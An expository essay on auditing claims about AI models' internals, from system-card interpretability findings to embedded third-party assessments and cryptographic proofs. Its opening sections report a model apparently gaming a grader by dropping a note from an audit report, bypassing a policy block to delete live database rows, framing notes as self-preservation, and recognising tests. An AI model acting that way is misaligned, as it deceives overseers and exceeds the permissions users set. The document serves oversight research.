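A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for its alignment assessment. In the later card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to help a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

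Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a larger search. An investigator agent read NLA descriptions of transcripts that other monitors had marked as concerning. It looked for cases where the descriptions seemed to contradict the model's stated reasoning or contained more than the model had expressed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the results. The main themes were:

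- treating a task as if it had a grader or hidden test;
- awareness that an action is destructive or goes beyond the request;
- awareness of attempts to manipulate the model;
- awareness of making up facts;
- treating notes to future sessions as self-preservation;
- imagining that a user had approved a destructive action.

In an example of the first theme, Opus 5 noticed during an expense audit that it was about to count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report left out the note. At the tokens where it wrote this plan, the NLA descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt did not mention a grader. Anyone can check that the note is missing, but the NLA descriptions are the only evidence that the model was thinking about a grader. It may simply have forgotten the note.

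In another example, a policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the job back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. NLA descriptions from just before the workaround suggested that the model believed the user had already approved. If that reading is right, the model was mistaken about permission rather than deliberately disobedient.

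The self-preservation readings are weaker evidence of a motive because they describe the notes in the third person, as a "self-preservation document", and don't express a wish to survive. Anthropic doesn't consider them concerning in themselves but thinks they are worth monitoring.

This search can find problems but can't show how common they are, because the transcripts were already suspicious and the investigator had instructions to look for mismatches. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot of the model, and the activations did not come from the version that Anthropic released. The investigator, the verbalizer and the model that grouped the findings are all from the Claude family, so they may share assumptions about what a misbehaving model would be thinking.

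The Opus 5 card also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8 per cent of the institute's unprompted runs. But when the institute asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95 per cent of the time. The institute says it is unclear whether models can act on such awareness without mentioning it, though some evidence suggests they can, so it can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in real use.

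Later cards quantify this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes figures from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model.

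| Model | Transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures aren't comparable with the readings for Opus 4.6, which required only one suggestive description out of 50. The newer scale is used to make a stronger claim, that awareness influenced what the model did, but a judge infers this from the evidence.

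cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. Even a model that is aware of a test in 43 per cent of transcripts might behave the same way in real use, in which case its test results would still be informative. To find out, Anthropic could rerun the same transcripts with the awareness direction suppressed and report how often the model's choices change. It would also need to suppress random directions of the same size, since any disturbance can change a model's behaviour.

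Such measurements are becoming more important because models' written reasoning may reveal less of what they compute. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved towards monitoring misbehaviour that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

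## What an independent auditor needs

System cards contain claims about a model's internals that nobody outside the company can check. For example, the evidence that Claude Opus 5 was thinking about a grader during its expense audit came from an NLA that Anthropic ran on weights it hasn't published. An outsider can't rerun the NLA to see whether it gives the same result.

An internal claim is auditable if three conditions hold:

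1. There is a record of how its authors found and tested it.
2. An auditor has enough access to the model, the data and the staff to repeat those tests and run new ones.
3. The auditor is free to report the result.

An independent auditor needs a record of the experiments, access to the model, and permission to publish. With only the record, the auditor can find contradictions in the researchers' account but can't catch a wrong number that fits the rest of it. An auditor who has access but no record can test the claim afresh, but may never learn that the researchers tried 20 layers and reported the only one that worked. If the auditor has both but can't publish, only the developer learns the results.

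### A record for one claim

Take the earlier claim that release 2.1 of a model encodes sarcasm, which requires a probe to label at least 85 per cent of restaurant reviews correctly and beat a word-counting classifier by ten percentage points. An audit record for this claim, with invented entries, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Release 2.1, with a checksum (a short code computed from the weights file) | The result comes from an earlier checkpoint |
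| Layer | Residual stream after layer 20, last token | A later team tests a different place and wrongly reports a failure |
| Data | 4,000 electronics and 2,000 restaurant reviews, with sources and labelling instructions | Duplicates, or labels that merely follow the star rating |
| Code | The exact version that produced the result | The script reads layer 19 because it counts from zero |
| Seeds | 0 to 9, each with its own sample of training reviews | The authors report the best of ten runs |
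| Hypothesis and date | Both thresholds, 3 March; first test on 10 March | The authors chose the thresholds after seeing the scores |
| Tests run | Probe, word counter, shuffled labels, untrained model | A missing baseline |
| Failures | Layers 12 and 16 missed the threshold; hotel reviews reached 71 per cent | Selective reporting, or too broad a claim |
| Tool versions | Software libraries, and the AI model that labelled the reviews | An update to the labelling model changes the "right" answers |
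| Reviewer | Name, employer, and which tests the reviewer reran | Nobody independent has repeated anything |

Suppose the probe labels 1,720 of the 2,000 restaurant reviews correctly, or 86 per cent, and so passes the first threshold. The auditor then inspects the data and finds that 400 of the reviews are copies of one sarcastic review. The probe labels that review correctly, so one success is counted 400 times. On the other 1,600 reviews it gets 1,320 right, or 82.5 per cent, and the claim fails. Rerunning the code with new seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, because every run uses the same test reviews.

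The date of the hypothesis and the list of failures depend on the researchers' honesty. The researchers can prove the date by depositing the hypothesis with an outside party before the test. To check the list of failures, an auditor can compare the record with the developer's computing logs. If the record lists three layers but the logs contain 20 runs of the same script, each on a different layer, the researchers need to explain why 17 runs are missing from the record.

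A claim based on an NLA needs a longer record, which should include every description the researchers sampled and the prompt given to any model that judged those descriptions. If only one of 50 descriptions mentions a grader, a reader should be able to see all 50. If an investigator agent produced the claim, the record should also include the agent's instructions and everything it did with its tools.

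Records also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Under this rule, the release of version 2.2 would make the sarcasm claim lapse until someone reruns the probe.

### How many published claims outsiders can check

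Two studies at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, measured how far developers' disclosures fall short of such a record. Both cover AI disclosures in general, not only claims about internals.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with it. Under a six-part rubric made for the study, 21 per cent of the claims were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and missing access to the context of the evaluation. Developers could remove the first two obstacles by writing better records, but removing the third would require giving auditors that access.

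Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 HELM benchmark reports on a three-point scale. It found 38.1 per cent well supported, 41.8 per cent in between and 20.1 per cent unsubstantiated. Safety claims were the least supported, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated.

One headline figure measures how well developers support their claims, and the other measures whether a reader could repeat the tests behind them. A developer can give a clear method and detailed results but still withhold the test questions a reader would need. Both figures also depend on the author's own grading of a small sample of 61 claims. Claims about a model's internals are probably harder to repeat, because a reader also needs the activations, and developers of the most capable models rarely publish the weights needed to compute them.

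### The dispute over black-box access

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. With the weights and activations, auditors can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently, study the model's mechanisms, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Documents, training data and the developer's own test results help them decide where to look.

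Black-box testing can't always verify claims about a model's internals. For example, two networks that compute XOR in different ways give the same answers to all four possible inputs, so an auditor can't tell them apart from their outputs alone.

The evidence is more mixed for finding bad behaviour. In AuditBench, the best tools were black-box. But an ordinary chat window doesn't allow prefilling or text completion, so auditors need more than a customer's access even for the best black-box methods.

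Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) extends the argument from the kind of access to its timing. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, gives three reasons why this is too late or too narrow:

- A model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it.
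- Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test.

Apollo cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It says tests of a final version couldn't have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue against a stronger demand, that nobody should deploy AI in fields such as medicine or credit until someone can explain the model's internals. They accept that internal evidence is useful, but don't think it should decide whether a model is deployed. One reason is that a model's abilities vary greatly between similar tasks, so permission should cover a particular use rather than the model in general. In an experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex managerial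 task, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

They also compare models with surgeons. Nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's thinking before letting her operate. Hospitals and regulators rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability, and the power to withdraw her licence. For AI, Konrad and colleagues propose calibrated verification, which has six requirements:

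- permission for a defined field of use;
- outputs that someone independent can check;
- monitoring after release;
- a named party who is responsible;
- a way for affected people to appeal;
- a procedure for withdrawing permission.

Each requirement i gets a score vᵢ of 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆).

Suppose a hospital's triage system meets five of six requirements, lacking only a right of appeal. Its average score is 0.83, but its minimum is 0, so the hospital isn't allowed to use it, however good the interpretability results are. Internal evidence is one of four kinds of evidence in the scheme, along with behavioural tests, independent review, and input from experts and affected people.

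The two positions are largely compatible, because Casper and colleagues ask what an auditor should be able to see, while Konrad and colleagues ask what should decide a deployment. If a developer cites a claim about the model's internals in its application, an independent auditor still needs white-box access to check it.

The surgeon comparison is weakest where a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a result in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real ones with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and people scored 0.92. Monitoring after release can catch frequent small errors in credit decisions, but it comes too late if a model behaves well until it can do something irreversible. Internal evidence might give earlier warning. Monitoring is also often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review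 in which only 9 per cent of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a prospective study of performance after release.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors with different access can reach the same conclusion with very different confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit relied on the company's own claims.

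At AAL-1, which matches the best audits of early 2026, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for all frontier models, meaning those no more than about a year behind the best. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. They require the auditor to assume still less, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

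Auditors should get more access for higher-level audits. This access can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material might go only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a confidentiality agreement.

In the sarcasm example, an auditor at a low assurance level could recompute the probe's accuracy from activations the developer supplies. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to confirm that those activations came from release 2.1 and not from a model that scores better, which may require cryptographic or hardware methods.

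An auditor with access may still lack independence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, choose their own measures, and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a developer. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Companies should be able to correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Some of Brundage's coauthors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which conduct such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them. That is a reason to want the body the paper recommends to oversee auditors, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

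### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise that assessors will receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. The table summarises the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described.

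| Assessor | Question or task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, results of training runs, flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many past transcripts |
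| Goodfire | Using interpretability to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see reasoning traces and rewards from training. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

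Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December, and OpenAI approves each person beforehand. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

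Transluce also controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI's evaluations detected deception in the released models but missed it in an internal one, Transluce could report both results to the committee but only the first to the public. It could warn readers that the restrictions affected its conclusions, but it couldn't tell them what was wrong.

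Apollo has a similar restriction on what it learns from staff. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its findings. Without this right, readers couldn't tell whether a report was inconclusive because the evidence was ambiguous or because the company withheld evidence.

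Goodfire's assessment deals most directly with internal evidence. Its interpretability researchers will analyse model internals during training, but their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though some will be published as the work goes on. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. Transluce's terms cover models, reasoning and documents but don't mention weights or activations. Unless Goodfire publishes in detail, the public may learn little from these assessments about OpenAI's claims regarding its models' internals.

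### What the critics object to

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. She argues that interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

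Requiring the company to join an auditor's conversations with staff is a particular problem for claims about a model's internal properties. An audit record lists the experiments its authors chose to include, and a colleague may be the only person who remembers the others. That colleague is less likely to speak up if the company has to be present.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Critics also object to the narrow scope of the assessments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saw outside auditors negotiating over small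 improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company being investigated decides much of the scope and gives each assessor different terms. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

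The pilots still give assessors more access than the usual test of a finished model, because Apollo and METR can examine checkpoints and records from training. But the company decides whether assessors can return next year, so those who want to have a reason not to offend it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked assessors for time to fix problems before they publish their findings. A short delay can protect users from a flaw that others might exploit, but an open-ended one would let the company decide when the public hears about it.

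A regulator with legal powers has less need to negotiate access. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess whether the company complies when its documents don't settle the question. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording doesn't mention weights or activations, though it seems broad enough to include them. These powers belong to the Commission and give other auditors no right of their own to examine a model.

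### When AI agents do the auditor's reading

An auditor with access to a company's internal records may find far more material than people can read. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

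Such errors can enter an audit without showing in the final report. Suppose agents read 10,000 transcripts and mark 200 as suspicious. If a person rechecks a random 60 of the 200 and finds no mistakes, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the 200 were wrongly marked. But this recheck doesn't measure how many suspicious transcripts the agents missed among the other 9,800. If there are 100, the agents have missed a third of the cases, and a random sample of 60 from the 9,800 would probably contain none of them. The auditor would need a sample of about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

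A second agent from the same family may repeat the first one's mistakes, so a person should reread the original passage behind every conclusion that affects the verdict. The audit record should contain the agents' versions, their instructions and the transcripts they dismissed, so that another auditor can look for what they missed.

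## Checking an explanation without seeing the weights

Developers have good reason to keep a model's weights secret, since anyone with a copy can run the model, but people who depend on the developer's explanations also have good reason to check them. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that refuses someone a loan. The applicant could use an honest explanation to prove discrimination in court, so the bank has an incentive to give one that does it no harm. It could even make the decision with one model and generate the explanation from another.

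Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can prepare the model for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore treats the conflict as one in which both sides have something to protect.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. For example, a model's owner can add a secret random number to the weights file, compute a checksum of the result and publish the checksum. A good commitment is binding, meaning the owner can't find different weights that fit the published value, and hiding, meaning the value reveals nothing about the weights. Without the random number, someone who guessed the weights could use the checksum to confirm the guess.

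A zero-knowledge proof then lets the owner prove a statement about the committed weights, such as "these weights give this applicant a score of 0.31". It has three defining properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the checker accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the owner has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted, whatever the owner tries.
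- Zero knowledge: the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

A short proof can cover a huge calculation because most of a network's computation consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck verifies a sum without recomputing it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe it as one of the main building blocks of proofs about neural networks. Suppose the owner claims that the four values of f(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 2xy, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 12.

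1. The owner adds up the values over y and sends the line s(x) = 2 + 8x. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 10 = 12.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, and calculates s(5) = 42. The owner sends the line for y at that x, t(y) = 16 + 10y. The checker confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 16 + 26 = 42.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, and confirms that t(3) and f(5, 3) are both 46.

An owner who claimed a total of 13 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The owner would then have to send another false line to match that wrong value, and the last step would expose the error. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. In real systems, the numbers are remainders after division by a large prime, and random masks hide the values the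 owner sends. For the last step, the owner opens the commitment at a single point.

### How ExpProof works

ExpProof applies these tools to LIME explanations. The bank's network design is public, but its weights are not.

1. The bank commits to its weights and to a secret random number, r₁, before it receives any queries.
2. A customer sends their data, x, and a random number of their own, r₂.
3. The bank returns a prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof.
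4. The customer checks the proof against the published commitment.

LIME explains a prediction f(x) by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near x. It samples n points zᵢ around x, runs the network on each, and gives each point a weight πᵢ = exp(−‖x − zᵢ‖²/σ²), so that nearby points count for more. It then finds the coefficients w that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w · zᵢ)² + Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first term penalises differences between the network and the simple model, and the second pushes unimportant coefficients to zero. The explanation is a list of the K largest coefficients and their input features.

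The sampled points have to be provably random, because a bank that could choose them could manipulate the explanation. Suppose the score is f = 0.2 × income + 0.6 × postcode, where both features are measured relative to the applicant's own values. For simplicity, we ignore the weights πᵢ and assume that the penalty is tiny. Random points vary both features, so LIME returns coefficients of about 0.2 and 0.6, and the applicant sees that postcode matters most. But if the bank samples only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the postcode never changes, so LIME returns 0.2 for income and 0 for postcode, even if the bank carries out every later step correctly.

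ExpProof therefore generates the points with a hash function from r₁ + r₂. The bank fixed r₁ before it saw r₂, and the customer chose r₂ without knowing r₁, so neither can control which points are sampled. The proof covers the sampling, the network's output at every sampled point, and the fit. For the fit, the bank only has to prove that w is close to the best possible answer, not how it found w. A second formula, known as the dual, gives a lower bound on the loss for any choice of w. If the bank's w has a loss of 5.02 and the bound is 5.00, its loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible.

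Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets about income and credit. Their neural networks have two layers of 16 hidden units and at most about 700 weights, and their random forests have five or six decision trees. With 300 sampled points, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate on a server with 64 processors. It took 0.12 seconds to check and was about 13 kilobytes long.

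### What a valid proof leaves open

The main limitation of such proofs can be put as a short argument:

1. A valid proof establishes that a stated procedure, run on the committed weights, produced this explanation.
2. The explanation is true of the model only if the procedure produces true explanations.
3. The proof doesn't test whether the procedure does.
4. A valid proof can therefore accompany a false explanation.

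Changing either input alone changes the XOR network's answer. But if LIME samples the four possible inputs and measures them from their midpoint, the best linear fit gives both inputs a coefficient of zero. The owner could then prove that LIME ran correctly and assigned no importance to either input.

Yadav and colleagues address a related weakness of LIME. If an applicant is far from the point where the decision would change, every sampled point gets the same answer and the explanation is uninformative. Their variant, BorderLIME, moves away from the applicant's data in several random directions until the decision changes, and runs LIME there. With BorderLIME, a proof takes 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17. They tested experimentally whether this gives better explanations by comparing the simple model's predictions with the network's at 1,000 nearby points.

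A bank could also train a biased model whose explanations look innocent, and then commit to that model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent this, and that doing so would require a proof of how the bank trained the model.

A proof about committed weights also doesn't show that the owner uses those weights for anyone else. ExpProof ties each customer's prediction and explanation to the same commitment. But if a chatbot's developer proves something about a committed model on an auditor's test questions, users may still be talking to a different model unless the answers they receive also come with proofs. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists substitutions that would save a provider money, such as switching to a smaller model under load, skipping layers or storing the weights less precisely. Song also cites an attack in which the owner commits to a nominally large model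 whose weights make most of its computation trivial.

Even when a model's owner is honest, a proof usually concerns a copy of the model. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the owner has to round the weights and calculations first. Rounding lowered the accuracy of Yadav and colleagues' networks by about 1 per cent. Song points out that a language model's rounded copy can diverge from the real one on long texts, in which case an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. An auditor who probed the copy's activations would face the same problem, because the deployed model's activations could differ.

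### A sketch of proofs about activations

LIME doesn't use activations, and no published system appears to prove the result of a probe or a patching experiment, so the method below is a sketch built from existing parts.

The nearest design comes from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. The auditor decides what to measure, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer commits to the activations at each layer and proves the result of the measurement. The result is a number calculated from the model's outputs, such as how well it predicts refusals, but it could come from a probe instead. For the sarcasm claim, the procedure might be:

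1. The owner commits to the weights, and both parties fix the layer, the token and the probe, (w, b).
2. The auditor chooses 2,000 restaurant reviews.
3. For each review, the owner commits to the activation h after layer 20 and proves that the committed weights produce it.
4. The owner reveals how many reviews the probe labels correctly, and proves that this count follows from the values of w · h + b.

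The probe adds little computation, since it needs only one multiplication for each number in h. Running the layers takes most of the time. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. At that rate, 2,000 reviews would take about three days on one processor, though stopping after layer 20 would shorten this.

The owner should reveal only the count, because a zero-knowledge proof doesn't protect the answers themselves. Each exact score gives an equation about the activation h. If h has 4,096 numbers, the exact scores of 4,096 suitably different probes on h would be enough to reconstruct it.

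In *NanoZK* (2026), each layer has its own proof with commitments to its input and output, and the checker confirms that one layer's output is the next layer's input. Patching deliberately breaks this match at one layer. To patch part of an activation from "The parents" into the run on "The parent", the owner would prove both runs separately. The owner would then prove that the new activation at the chosen layer matches the one from "The parent" except in the patched part, which comes from "The parents", and prove the remaining layers from there. The whole experiment would take two to three times as much work as proving a single run.

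An NLA description would be harder to prove, because the verbalizer picks each word partly at random. An owner who controlled the randomness could generate 50 descriptions and present the one that doesn't mention a grader. As with LIME, the two parties would have to generate the random numbers jointly.

### How far proofs are from frontier models

Xia and colleagues explain that generating proofs is slow partly because AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The owner also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one step of light fine-tuning for a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the system handles one layer at a time.

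| System | Model | Reported cost of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, only some of them active for each token | About 72 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion parameters | About 103 times as long as generating the reply |

These figures come from different hardware and cover different statements. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only active parameters. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a 32-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't yet hide the weights, and part of its advantage over zkLLM comes from a faster processor.

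At FlashProve's rate, proving a 10,000-token transcript from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about nine minutes. The real figure would be higher, because FlashProve's result is for texts of 1,024 tokens, and attention accounts for more of the computation in longer texts. Proving one important finding about a large model may therefore soon be practical, but proving every reply to every user still takes far too much computation. Xia and colleagues do list one company's claim to prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer-reviewed.

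Song reduces the work by checking a random sample of the computation. If half the blocks are wrong, ten random checks find at least one of them 99.9 per cent of the time. This works well against a provider that secretly runs a smaller model. But if only one block in a thousand is wrong, 153 checks find a wrong one only about 14 per cent of the time, and that block might produce the activation an auditor wants to probe. Even with sampling, Song suggests proving only about 1 per cent of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them.

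### Secure hardware and hosted access

People who accept a zero-knowledge proof still have to trust the cryptography and the software that translates the model into a provable calculation. Secure hardware is much faster but requires trusting a company.

An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its data and keeps out all other software on the machine, including the operator's. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code it has loaded. In NVIDIA's H100, the enclave covers the whole graphics processor. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the ordinary processor beside it has to be an enclave too, because it handles the weights and the unencrypted text.

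In a verifiable clean room, the owner supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test. Both approve the code and check the attestation, and only the agreed results leave the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for this that would give auditors signals from inside the model, but not its raw weights, and limit how much information could leave.

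Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested such a design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The design's tools would let an auditor capture activations and intervene by steering the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) that the enclave added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform.

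That figure excludes the slowdown from the interpretability tool, which prevents the processor from replaying a recorded sequence of operations. In one set of runs, the model took 0.445 seconds on its own, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool and an enclave. The full audit took almost five times as long as normal use, but still far less time than a zero-knowledge proof would take.

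*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had used enclaves to test a commercial Gemini Flash Lite model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. The tests covered the model's outputs but not its activations. They ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the enclaves to hide their prompts from the company operating the machines.

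Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust the chip not to leak secrets through side channels such as timing or power use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, adds that enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and aren't yet practical for the largest models. An attestation also confirms only which code ran, so it will still be valid if the agreed script mistakenly reads layer 19 instead of layer 20.

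With hosted access, the model's owner runs the auditor's experiments on its own servers and returns the activations or results. This needs no special hardware, but the auditor has to trust the owner to use the right model and return the real values. The owner also risks exposing details of the model, because even the length of an activation vector reveals the width of the network.

Cryptographic commitments could make hosted access more trustworthy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to all of a 7-billion-parameter model's activations in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the same run. The owner then reveals the activations and weights along a path through the network so that a checker can recalculate the activations. This exposes some of the weights, and the protocol relies on an experimentally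 supported assumption as well as on cryptography.

All these methods require the auditor to specify the test in advance, but an investigation often changes course as evidence comes in. *Auditor in a box* suggests putting a trusted language model inside the protected machine to act as the auditor. Such a model could follow up on a strange activation without revealing it to anyone outside. Both parties would then have to trust the hardware and the AI auditor's judgement, including its ability to resist manipulation by either of them.

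### Accountability beyond what can be proved

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) criticise the whole approach. Verifying a claim by calculation first requires turning a governance problem into a mathematical one. They argue that existing methods make systematic errors in this step, which dishonest developers can exploit and which lead people to trust the results too much.

The applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair, but the proof shows only that LIME ran correctly on the committed weights. The bank could exploit this gap, because a valid proof may make the refusal look more legitimate without making it easier to challenge.

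Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* measures accountability by whether people can contest a decision, get an explanation and compel a correction. It cites the American insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied using a computer system. If Cigna had proved that its software ran as specified, patients would still have received the same vague letters and faced the same appeal process.

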